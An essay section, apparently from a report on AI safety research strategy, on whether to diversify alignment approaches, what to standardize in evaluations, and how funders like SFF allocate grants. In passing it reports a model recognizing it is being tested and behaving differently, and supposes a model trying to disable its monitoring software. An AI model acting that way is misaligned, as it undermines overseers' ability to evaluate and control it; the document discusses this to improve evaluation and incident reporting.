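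Mixed communities can still be useful. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argues that implausible assumptions are why the original model implies that everyone should explore. In her own landscape model, having some scientists explore and others follow is beneficial, with one restriction. Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, simulated scientists looking for the statistical model that had generated their data. Some tested small changes to the accepted model, some added to it, some ignored it, and some repeated earlier experiments. Innovative research found the true model sooner, but a mixture of strategies gave the best balance between finding it quickly, keeping it once found, and getting reproducible results.

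The best-known mathematical argument for diverse teams is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Singer and Garzino Demo summarize it as showing that diverse groups can be expected to outperform groups of experts on hard enough problems. They use it to argue for teams of different AI agents instead of a single very capable system.

Suppose, for example, the best problem solver always gets stuck at a solution worth 90 points. A weaker one usually gets stuck at 60 but knows how to turn the 90-point solution into one worth 100. Ten copies of the best solver will never get past 90, while a team with both will reach 100.

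The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem assumes almost all of its conclusion. Hong and Page assume that wherever the group gets stuck, someone in the available pool can improve the solution. A large enough random team will therefore include whoever it needs. Their expert team, by contrast, ends up as copies of the single best solver. Thompson concluded that the mathematics doesn't show that diversity matters more than ability in real groups, where experts differ from each other.

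The assumption that someone can always help is especially hard to defend in alignment, where nobody may know how to solve the problem yet. The theorem also assumes that team members agree on which of two solutions is better. Two alignment researchers with different views of how AI could go wrong might each see the other's improvement as a step backwards. The theorem is a reason to look for people who know something the current team doesn't, but adding unusual people at random may not help.

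### The dispute in alignment

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for a diversified portfolio of safety research. They pointed out that if a field puts everything into the option with the highest expected value and that option fails, the whole field fails. They compared this to finance, where investors spread their money to avoid such losses.

An interpretability researcher replied that the comparison was mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce the variance of their returns and accept a lower average return in exchange. People working on AI safety want to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so variance in itself doesn't matter, and they should ask how much each additional researcher reduces that risk.

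The reply is right about finance, but it doesn't refute the case for variety. In Kitcher's model, the only goal is to maximize the field's chance of success, and dividing the researchers between A and B raises that chance from 0.795 to 0.846. This gain doesn't require giving up expected value to reduce risk. It comes from diminishing returns on A and the possibility that B will work when A doesn't.

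The critic also gave three reasons why diminishing returns might not settle the question. One was that the field was very small compared with machine learning. Someone who works on a topic alone accomplishes little, and the first few colleagues make each other more productive, so diminishing returns begin only later. The field might not have reached that point.

Another reason for concentrating effort was that alignment work might reduce the risk only once it is fully mature. If so, half-finished approaches would be worth nothing, and the field should put all its effort into the most promising one. This is the same situation as when an approach needs at least 80 people. The assumption is most plausible for methods that need large experiments or plans in which every part has to work, and less plausible for a theoretical idea that one person might prove or disprove.

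The last reason was comparative advantage. The critic was much more productive at interpretability than at anything else they had tried, and moving such people to a neglected approach would waste their skills. In the two-approach example, suppose everyone is half as productive on B as on A. The best split is still about 68 to 32, and the chance of success is 0.823, so the benefit of dividing the field is a little over half what it was. But researchers have different strengths, and for someone better at proving theorems than at running experiments, comparative advantage is a reason to work on an unpopular theoretical approach.

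The critic still concluded that a diverse portfolio was probably good because it would provide information. This may be the best argument for variety when approaches need many people. Suppose a few researchers could find out early whether A was workable at all. If it wasn't, all 100 could switch to B. If we ignore the time and staff spent on the test, the chance of success would be about 0.874, higher than with the best fixed split. This strategy also works if each approach needs 80 people to succeed, as long as a much smaller group can discover that an approach will fail.

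Kitcher assumes that researchers can recognize a correct answer when they find one, and this strategy depends on a similar ability. If nobody can tell whether A is workable until developers use it on a dangerously capable system, the field will learn the answer too late to switch. Switching would also require someone who still understood B.

The time available matters even without such a test. In another of his models, Kitcher compares putting everyone on the more likely of two theories with dividing them until one theory wins. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, and let p be the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. Putting everyone on the true theory is worth u₁, putting everyone on the false one costs u₁, and settling the question by dividing the field is worth u₂. With enough people on both theories, dividing them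 is better if:

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose settling the question is worth half as much as having had everyone work on the true theory from the start. Dividing the field is then better whenever p is above 0.4 if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but never better if they are 0.8 and 0.2. Short timelines to very powerful AI probably lower both p and u₂, so people who expect it within a few years have more reason to concentrate on their favorite approach. This holds only if they have good grounds for preferring that approach, because when q₁ and q₂ are nearly equal, even a small chance of settling the question justifies dividing the field.

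### Is the field still too small?

Kitcher's model gives a threshold below which a field is too small for variety. With the original return functions, a field with fewer than 36 researchers should put all of them on A. Above that number, it should split additional recruits equally between A and B, because the return on A has fallen enough to match the return on B.

The threshold depends on how many people an approach needs. If each approach needed ten times as many researchers to make the same progress (n/200 in the formulas instead of n/20), the threshold would be about 358 researchers. According to the field growth estimate, technical AI safety grew from about 300 full-time researchers in 2022 to 600 in 2025. On these assumptions, the field was too small to divide when Hendrycks and Woodside made their argument, but by 2025 it should have had about 479 people on A and 121 on B.

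Nobody has measured these return functions for alignment, so the calculation shows only that doubling the field could reverse the answer. Just past the threshold, dividing the 600 would raise the chance of success only from 0.760 to 0.777. Much of the growth may also have gone to company teams that nobody can reassign to a neglected approach.

A larger field can also spread itself too thinly. If 600 researchers were divided equally among the 74 agendas in the Arb Research table, each agenda would have about eight people. That may be plenty for a mathematical theory but far too few for an approach that requires training large models. A funder could ask the people working on each agenda what they would do with five more colleagues and what they would have to drop with five fewer. The answers would be biased, since almost everyone wants more staff, but specific plans would give outside reviewers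 something to compare. If five more people would run more of the same experiments on a popular approach but could finally test the main idea of a neglected one, it may be better to add them to the neglected one, even if it is less likely to work.

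## What to standardize and what to leave varied

Organizations can pursue very different approaches and still report their results the same way. Common standards save effort and make it easier for outsiders to check the work, but a mistake in a standard affects everyone who uses it. A field therefore has to decide case by case what to standardize.

### What common standards make possible

Suppose one lab reports that its model deceived people in 2 percent of trials, while another reports 10 percent. The first lab's model may be more honest, or the lab may have asked easier questions or counted only outright lies. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that evaluation reports state the system's version, its environment, the task, how the testers tried to draw out the behavior, what counted as success, and the assumptions that connect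 the result to a risk. With that information, a third group could repeat both tests or explain why their results differ.

Many measurements don't yet allow this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) stated that ways of measuring AI risk generally lacked standardization, repeatability and precision. It cited evidence that simple choices in an experiment's design could greatly change what it seemed to show about an AI system's values.

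Standards also help outside auditors. According to Song and colleagues, an audit should ideally hide the model's parameters from the auditor and the choice of tests from the developer. Building one secure system for this would be cheaper than negotiating access with each company. Auditors also need safety frameworks they can compare. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they require tests, and what happens when a model reaches a threshold. An auditor could check whether each company had kept its own promises but would struggle to say which company was safer.

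Incident reports are most useful when people can combine them. If five companies each see a rare failure once, nobody will notice the pattern unless the reports describe it in similar terms. The 2026 Singapore Consensus compares shared reporting to rival aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. Bengio and colleagues say too few incident reports currently exist to tell how well companies' risk management works.

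A common vocabulary makes it easier for people to change employers. For example, Song and colleagues take the terms "validation" (checking whether someone built the right system) and "verification" (checking whether they built it correctly) from systems engineering. A researcher who learned these terms at Dogwood could use them at Cedar. But a course that teaches the vocabulary may also spread assumptions about which problems matter.

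### How two international reports handled disagreement

Governments can act more easily when researchers give them a shared position. The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight drafted a synthesis of existing research agendas and revised it after several rounds of comments, looking for points of broad agreement.

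When researchers used a term in different ways, Song and colleagues picked one definition without claiming it was the best. They treated expert disagreement about a risk as a reason for more research. Their main example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts think this is implausible and others think it is likely, but both groups can support better ways of assessing the risk.

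This makes agreement easier to reach, but it doesn't settle how much a funder should spend on each topic. The 2026 edition acknowledges that not all contributors agree on how to rank the research objectives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies less on agreement. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers, but an independent writing team decided what to include, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues present both views on loss of control and trace the dispute to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it. Explaining the dispute this way is more helpful to someone choosing what to research, because it identifies the questions whose answers might change people's minds.

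A consensus process can include unusual approaches. Song and colleagues included methods for building systems that are guaranteed to meet their specifications, although few papers in the Arb Research table are about making AI safe by construction. The 2026 edition suggests using Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI systems. However, Yoshua Bengio, who proposed Scientist AI with colleagues, served on the committees for both editions. A similar idea without a supporter on the committee might not have been included.

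The international report and the Singapore Consensus are also less independent of each other than they may look. Bengio chairs the report, the Consensus draws on it, and some of the same people worked on both. A government that finds the same claim in both shouldn't count it as two separate confirmations.

### A flawed yardstick: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified measures whether AI can fix real software bugs. It isn't an alignment benchmark, but OpenAI used such measurements in the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities.

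The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Some of the tests rejected correct changes, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one independently. It released a selection of 500 in August 2024, which companies widely used to report their models' progress.

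In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

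They found serious flaws in at least 82 of these 138 problems, or 59.4 percent. In 49 cases, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation," a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In 26 cases, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The other seven had a mixture of flaws.

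The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, and the full share is at least that high because OpenAI didn't audit every problem. If nobody could fairly solve any of the 82, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, only slightly above the best score at the time.

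Some of the answers had also appeared in models' training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. It had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, so the benchmark was partly measuring memory.

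The shared benchmark spread these errors to every company that reported a score, even though three independent reviewers had checked each problem. But sharing it also helped people find the errors. The slowdown was easy to see because many models had taken the same test. Engineers could read the problems and tests, and OpenAI could compare models from three companies. Similar flaws might have survived much longer if each company had used its own secret test. But the models could memorize the answers only because the problems and solutions were public.

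OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and switched to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found rarer and milder signs of memorization. Epoch AI, a research organization, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 problems and uses its own software setup, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with those companies report.

The case is less reassuring for safety tests. Disappointing scores gave OpenAI a reason to look for flaws, but an error in a safety test could make a dangerous model look safe, and a company has little incentive to investigate a good result. OpenAI's audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong answers, because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed.

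### Safety benchmarks that tracked capability

A benchmark without such errors can still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They combined these into one capability score, which explained about 71 percent of the variation between models. Then they calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and the capability score's ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 would mean no relationship.

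Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences had high correlations. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks.

That comparison makes the overlap look somewhat larger than it is, because a score that combines 12 benchmarks is less noisy than a score from just one. Judging from the 71 percent figure, a typical capability benchmark would correlate at about 0.84 with the combined score. MT-Bench comes close to this, while Chatbot Arena is well below it. Both mostly measure whether people like a model's answers, which few alignment researchers would accept as a full test of alignment. A low correlation wouldn't show that a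 benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a meaningless test would have one too.

The models in the study are now old, but the concern about safetywashing has spread from benchmarks to research methods. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns of it when discussing scalable oversight, which uses weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. Companies could use such methods to build systems that people can't reliably monitor, so progress in oversight may not make AI safer overall.

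Another growing problem is that some models now recognize when they're being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the results weren't reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

Ren and colleagues made two proposals that the field could adopt separately. One is that new safety benchmarks should report their correlation with capability, which would give readers useful information for little extra work. The other is to define AI safety research as work on goals that researchers can empirically separate from general capability. That would settle for everyone the disputed question of what counts as safety research, and it could exclude an approach that improves safety and capability together.

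### Four questions for each item

Before adopting a standard, a research director or funder can ask:

1. **Who relies on it?** The case for a standard is strongest when outsiders need to compare or combine what different organizations produce.
2. **How would someone notice an error?** If an error would be hard to see, or would look like good news, the field needs at least one independent alternative.
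3. **How costly would it be to change later?** A costly standard should begin as a trial with a date for review. For example, some rules apply only to models that took more than a certain amount of computing power to train. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve models by using more computing power when people run them, which may make such thresholds less effective.
4. **Does it fix a format or an assumption?** A format determines how people record or exchange information. An assumption determines what they believe about the problem.

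If the answers conflict, it helps to divide the item into smaller parts and ask again. The table does this for four items.

| Item | Who relies on it | How an error would show | Cost of changing it | What to share | What to leave varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Other developers, researchers and governments | Some incidents fit no category, but unreported ones stay hidden | Moderate, because old reports lack the new details | Basic fields and a way to exchange reports | Explanations of the cause |
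| Evaluation methods | Developers, auditors and governments | Bad scores attract scrutiny, but good ones may not | High once release decisions depend on the scores | What a report must disclose, plus a few benchmarks with expiry dates | Most tests |
| Threat models | The organization, and anyone its systems could harm | Perhaps only when an unlisted harm occurs | High, because tests and safeguards depend on them | A template and a minimum list of threats | Which threats get the most attention |
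| Hiring criteria | Employers, applicants and training programs | Rarely, because employers don't follow the people they reject | High, because staff stay for years and choose later hires | Descriptions of basic skills | Backgrounds and views of the problem |

The case for a common standard is strongest for incident reporting, but the standard should define incidents carefully. Bengio and colleagues describe incident reporting as sharing cases in which AI has caused direct or indirect harm. Under that definition, a company wouldn't have to report a model that tried to disable its monitoring software and failed. Alignment researchers might learn more from that case than from many harmful ones, so a standard reporting form should cover near misses. It should also include space for a plain-language description. A form with fields for only one system and one user would have poorly described the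 July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved 1,200 agents.

The most useful part of an evaluation to standardize is the report. Organizations can design different tests and still disclose the same facts about them. A few common benchmarks are worth keeping for comparison, preferably with some secret questions and a fixed replacement date. A company should avoid basing a major release decision on one shared test. If a second team designs another test without seeing the first, the two tests are less likely to contain the same mistake.

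Threat models describe who or what might cause harm and how. They are mostly assumptions, and differences between them can reveal gaps. In Bengio and colleagues' comparison of the frameworks of late 2025, Google DeepMind listed harmful manipulation and misalignment as risks, while OpenAI and Anthropic didn't list either as a separate category. If all three had copied one list, an outsider would have had less reason to ask about risks missing from it.

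A common template would make such gaps easier to find. It could have fields for what the attacker wants, whether the attacker is a person or an AI system, and which safeguards would have to fail. Governments can also require every company to consider certain threats. A small team might then have time only for the required threats, so reviewers should ask each organization to add at least one of its own.

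The case for standardization is weakest for hiring criteria. Shared descriptions of basic skills, such as running a controlled experiment, help applicants and training programs. But if every employer required publications at machine learning conferences, Birch might not be able to hire the mathematicians it needs, and nobody would see the research they would have done. Common scoring rules for grants could have a similar effect.

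### Where "common formats, varied assumptions" breaks

The answers for these four items mostly fit a simple rule of sharing formats and letting assumptions vary. This is a good starting point, but some formats contain assumptions. Song and colleagues explain that scientists don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's AI systems have, so most alignment research in practice tries to make systems behave as intended. A reporting form based on this definition would have a place to record what a model did, but might not have one for why. A group that suspected a model of behaving well for the wrong reasons would then have nowhere to report its evidence. One way to catch this problem is to ask people who hold minority views to fill in a draft of the form before anyone adopts it.

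Some formats should also vary. If all safety tests have the same layout and style, a model may learn to recognize them. Common formats are therefore safer for reports that people read than for tests that models see.

Finally, organizations sometimes need to share an assumption because one organization's mistake can harm everyone. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, and other people can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The 2026 Singapore Consensus therefore recommends testing what such a model could do if someone retrained it for harm. It would be unwise to let each company decide for itself whether anyone would try. They can all assume that someone will when they decide whether to release a model, while their researchers continue to disagree about which safeguards could survive the retraining.

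## How funders can keep unusual approaches alive

An unusual approach can disappear simply because nobody pays for it. Companies decide what their own alignment teams study. Outside the companies, whether a neglected idea survives depends largely on a few philanthropic funders and the rules they use to compare proposals.

### Who pays in late 2026

Manifund keeps a running estimate of what the main AI safety funders give. The table uses its figures as of November 1, 2026.

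| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 2% |
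| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | 3% |

Coefficient Giving's share of the listed money falls from 72 percent in 2025 to 54 percent in 2026. The effective number of funders, calculated the same way as for approaches, rises from 1.8 to 3.0. Much of that change depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of its AI resilience grants. Without the foundation, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62 percent.

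These figures are rough, and they count some money twice because funders give to each other. They also cover policy, security and training, so they don't show who pays for alignment research. Even so, Coefficient Giving is growing very fast. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

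The funding sources in the table are also less separate than they look. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. SFF used to rely on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is funding $29 million of the $63 million recommended in SFF's main round. Both men also back the first round of Lightcone Commons. A researcher who is rejected by Coefficient and then applies to the other two will meet different evaluators, but some of the money will still come from Moskovitz.

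Few people make these decisions. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

Much of the expected new money would come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values those pledges at $112 billion at the listing price. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledges at about $38 billion.

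Sums like these can shrink as quickly as they grow. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that they closed at just over $97. That fall cut the value of the founders' pledges by almost $20 billion in one day, more than ten times what every funder in the table expects to give in 2026.

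Little of this money is available yet, because many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledges also aren't legally binding, and donors may prefer global health or animal welfare. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said new giving could reach about $40 billion a year for all causes. His estimate assumes that OpenAI also goes public and that donors spend 10 percent of their assets each year.

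Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also have some financial exposure to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021, and the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports a November 2025 estimate of $500 million for the stake, alongside about $21 billion in other wealth and foundation assets. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, and ignoring dilution, 0.8 percent would be worth about $14 billion, or as much as two-fifths of the couple's combined fortune, though the actual holding could be much smaller.

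Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. This is truer of the expected funding than of current funding, since the couple could keep funding the field even if Anthropic's shares became worthless. But if the new donors come to provide most of the money, a crash in AI valuations would make most of them poorer at once. A serious AI accident could cause such a crash, and the field would then lose funding just when it most needed alternatives to the approach that had failed.

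Some funders avoid financial exposure to AI companies. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. Its priorities are mostly international cooperation and building up the field in Asia and Europe, so it doesn't do much to diversify funding for technical research. Coefficient says that when it invests in for-profit AI companies, it will by default donate the equity to a malaria charity.

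### Would new donors judge independently?

Suppose five funders each have a 20 percent chance of supporting an unusual proposal. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance is still 20 percent, however much money they have between them.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post about effective altruism, argues that Anthropic's new donors share a source of information, a social network, advisers and a financial interest in the company, so their giving could converge without anyone coordinating it. The post acknowledges that some may fund the company's critics, and that governments and older foundations have begun to fund the field. It describes its claim as testable, and the donors' first few years of grants should provide a test.

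Funders' staff and advice overlap as well. The OpenAI Foundation hired the head of its life sciences work from Coefficient. Longview mostly advises other donors, and Coefficient is expanding its advisory service. An experienced adviser can help a busy donor spot a weak team or an experiment somebody has already tried. But twenty donors who follow the same adviser add no judgement of their own, so a donor who wants to widen the field could ask an adviser whom their other clients already fund.

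KSL reports that Berger expects plenty of room for other organizations and doesn't think Coefficient will be overwhelmingly dominant. Whether that makes the funding more varied depends on how those organizations choose what to fund.

### Averages and champions

Three reviewers might score one proposal 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and another 10, 4 and 4.

| Rule | 7, 7, 7 | 10, 4, 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
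| Highest average wins | 7 | 6 | First proposal |
| Any reviewer can veto with a score below 5 | Passes | Fails | First proposal |
| One score of 9 or more is enough | Fails | Passes | Second proposal |

Averaging reviewers' scores suits a funder who wants few failures, but it is a poor way to find an idea that only one reviewer understands, because two puzzled colleagues can outvote that reviewer. Under a champion rule, one strong backer is enough to fund a project. This can be worthwhile even if most of the projects fail, as long as the successes are large. If a steady project is worth 1 unit, and an unusual one is worth 10 when its backer is right and nothing otherwise, the backer has to be right only a little more than one time in ten for the unusual project to be the better choice.

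Under a champion rule, one reviewer's bad judgement can get a worthless proposal through, and the risk grows with the number of reviewers. If each reviewer independently has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly giving such a proposal a 10, it has a 14 percent chance of passing a panel of three. With 12 reviewers the chance is 46 percent, and with 40 it is 87 percent. A champion rule therefore needs some way to ration each reviewer's support, for instance a limited budget or one guaranteed grant a year.

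### What studies of grant review have found

Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl tested how experts treat new ideas in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They ran a real grant competition at a leading medical school and randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers. They measured novelty by looking for pairs of research keywords that had not appeared together in earlier papers.

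In a study that used random assignment, reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also marked down proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because specialists see more of the flaws. So a funder can't solve the problem just by finding reviewers who know the subject better. The random assignment makes this strong evidence about how reviewers score, but the study didn't test whether the novel proposals would have led to better research, so some may have deserved their low scores.

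*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, examines what happens after selection by comparing two ways of funding life scientists. During the study period, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funded people for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was fairly tolerant of early failure. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were usually shorter and paid for a specific project.

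The researchers compared 73 HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes. They estimated that HHMI support increased the number of papers scientists published by 39 percent, and the number among the top 1 percent most cited by 96 percent. HHMI investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least cited earlier work. A funder should expect more of both very successful and unsuccessful papers if scientists are taking larger risks.

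HHMI didn't choose its investigators at random, and it gave them more money and prestige, so the longer grants may not explain the whole difference. Citations are also a doubtful measure for alignment, where a popular paper may rest on an assumption that everyone else shares. But a theorist with one year of funding has an obvious reason to choose a project that will show progress by month ten. Bob faces this pressure in Wentworth's story about two newcomers.

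Large funders offer longer grants to groups they already trust. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. An unknown group with an odd idea may need a long commitment even more, but it has less of a track record to justify one. A funder could start such a group with a small three-year grant instead of a large one-year grant.

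### The S-process as an algorithm

SFF's method for choosing grants, the S-process, combines a champion rule with limited budgets. In outline, it works like this:

1. Applicants submit proposals, and a group of part-time "recommenders" investigates them.
2. Each recommender gets a share of the budget to allocate in a simulation.
3. For every applicant, each recommender states how valuable the next dollar would be, given how much the applicant has already received.
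4. The software goes around the recommenders. On each turn, it gives a small sum from one recommender's budget to the applicant that this recommender values most at that point, counting the money that others have already allocated.
5. When the budgets run out, recommenders see the result, discuss it, revise their values, and run the simulation again.
6. The funders review the recommendations and decide what to pay.

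A small example shows how this differs from averaging. Mei and Omar each have $200,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. The applicants are Alder, which trains models to debate each other, and Birch, which proves theorems.

| Value of the next $100,000 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei on Birch | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Mei on Alder | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Omar on Birch | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Omar on Alder | 7 | 6 | 4 |

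Mei's first $100,000 goes to Birch and Omar's goes to Alder. On the next turn, Mei still prefers Birch (6 against 5) and Omar still prefers Alder, so each applicant receives $200,000. If the two had pooled their $400,000 and followed their average values, Alder would have received $300,000 and Birch only $100,000. If Birch can't hire anyone for less than $200,000, that difference could decide whether it survives.

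The S-process also has weaknesses. If Omar expects Mei to pay for a project they both like, he can understate its value and save his budget for something else. If everyone does this, a popular project could get too little money. The recommenders also discuss the proposals before the final run, which corrects factual mistakes but can lead a project's only supporter to give up on a good idea.

The method can be unpredictable. In the 2026 round, according to Manifund, SFF expected its "Freedom" track to distribute $2–4 million, but it became the largest track, at $31 million. About $10 million of the round, or 16 percent, went through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender." The name suggests that SFF added an averaging rule to the champion rule, which may be a sensible hedge.

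The round also showed that recommenders don't have the final word. The head of the organization that runs the process said it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications they recommended did not go ahead. SFF then created a panel of nine outside organizations, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, to comment on disputed grants. The panel can't block a grant, but disputed grants are the ones a champion rule is supposed to protect, and established organizations may be poor judges of ideas that challenge their own. In October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for Wentworth, citing public statements it found objectionable rather than his research. A researcher with only one funder can lose all their funding in such a decision, whatever the reason.

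### Regranting and reserved budgets

In regranting, a funder gives individuals their own budgets and lets them choose grants without a committee. Under SFF's Speculation Grants, about 40 people can each approve up to roughly $400,000–500,000. A grant from any one of them guarantees a place in the next S-process round, so an applicant with an unusual approach has to convince only one person to be considered there. More than 95 percent of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant.

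Regranting also limits the damage from one person's bad judgment, because a regrantor with 2 or 3 percent of the budget can't waste more than that. It makes very small grants practical too. Manifund made 144 grants with $6 million in 2025, an average of about $42,000. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes looking for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply to systems far more capable than people. A committee that wanted results on current models might reject much of that work.

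However, regranters tend to know the same people. If a funder picks 40 regranters from one social network, they may hold similar opinions and give a lot of the money to their friends. The funder could instead choose regranters who disagree about which assumptions are likely to fail, and replace some of them each year.

A funder can also reserve part of its budget for approaches that few others support. This protects them from direct competition with popular work, though someone has to decide which approaches count as neglected. If the funder judges an approach by its name, applicants can rename what they already do. A better test is whether the approach could succeed when the main ones fail, which the funder can assess with a table of failure modes like Dung and Mai's. The right size for the reserve depends on how quickly extra money stops helping the popular approaches.

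The Corrigibility Research Fund is a small example of a funder supporting research on AI that accepts correction or shutdown. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Including $75,000 in prizes for existing work, it has paid out about $207,000, roughly 0.01 percent of what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. The number of applicants suggests that money was a constraint, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good.

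A reserve can also fail by forcing a funder to spend on weak work, unless unspent money carries over to the next year. But if the reserve goes unspent for several years, either the field has few good alternatives or the funder doesn't know where to look. A request for proposals that names no preferred topics would help the funder find out which.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject unsound proposals, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones directly, and draw lots among the rest. Advocates argue that reviewers can usually recognize a bad proposal but can't reliably rank good ones. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications that the NIH had funded. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more similar than scores for different applications.

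Several funders have tried awarding grants by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing so in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, drawing from proposals that a panel had judged viable and potentially transformative. In a survey of applicants by Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020), 63 percent of respondents accepted the lottery for these grants and 25 percent opposed it, but only 40 percent supported lotteries for other grants. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots among proposals it can't separate on quality, and the British Academy has tested a lottery for small grants in the humanities and social sciences.

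These trials show that lotteries are practical and that many researchers accept them, but not that lotteries lead to better or more original research. If the reviewers who screen proposals dislike novelty, they will reject many unusual ones before the lottery. They should therefore judge only whether the team could do the work and whether the argument contains a fatal error, not whether they expect the project to succeed.

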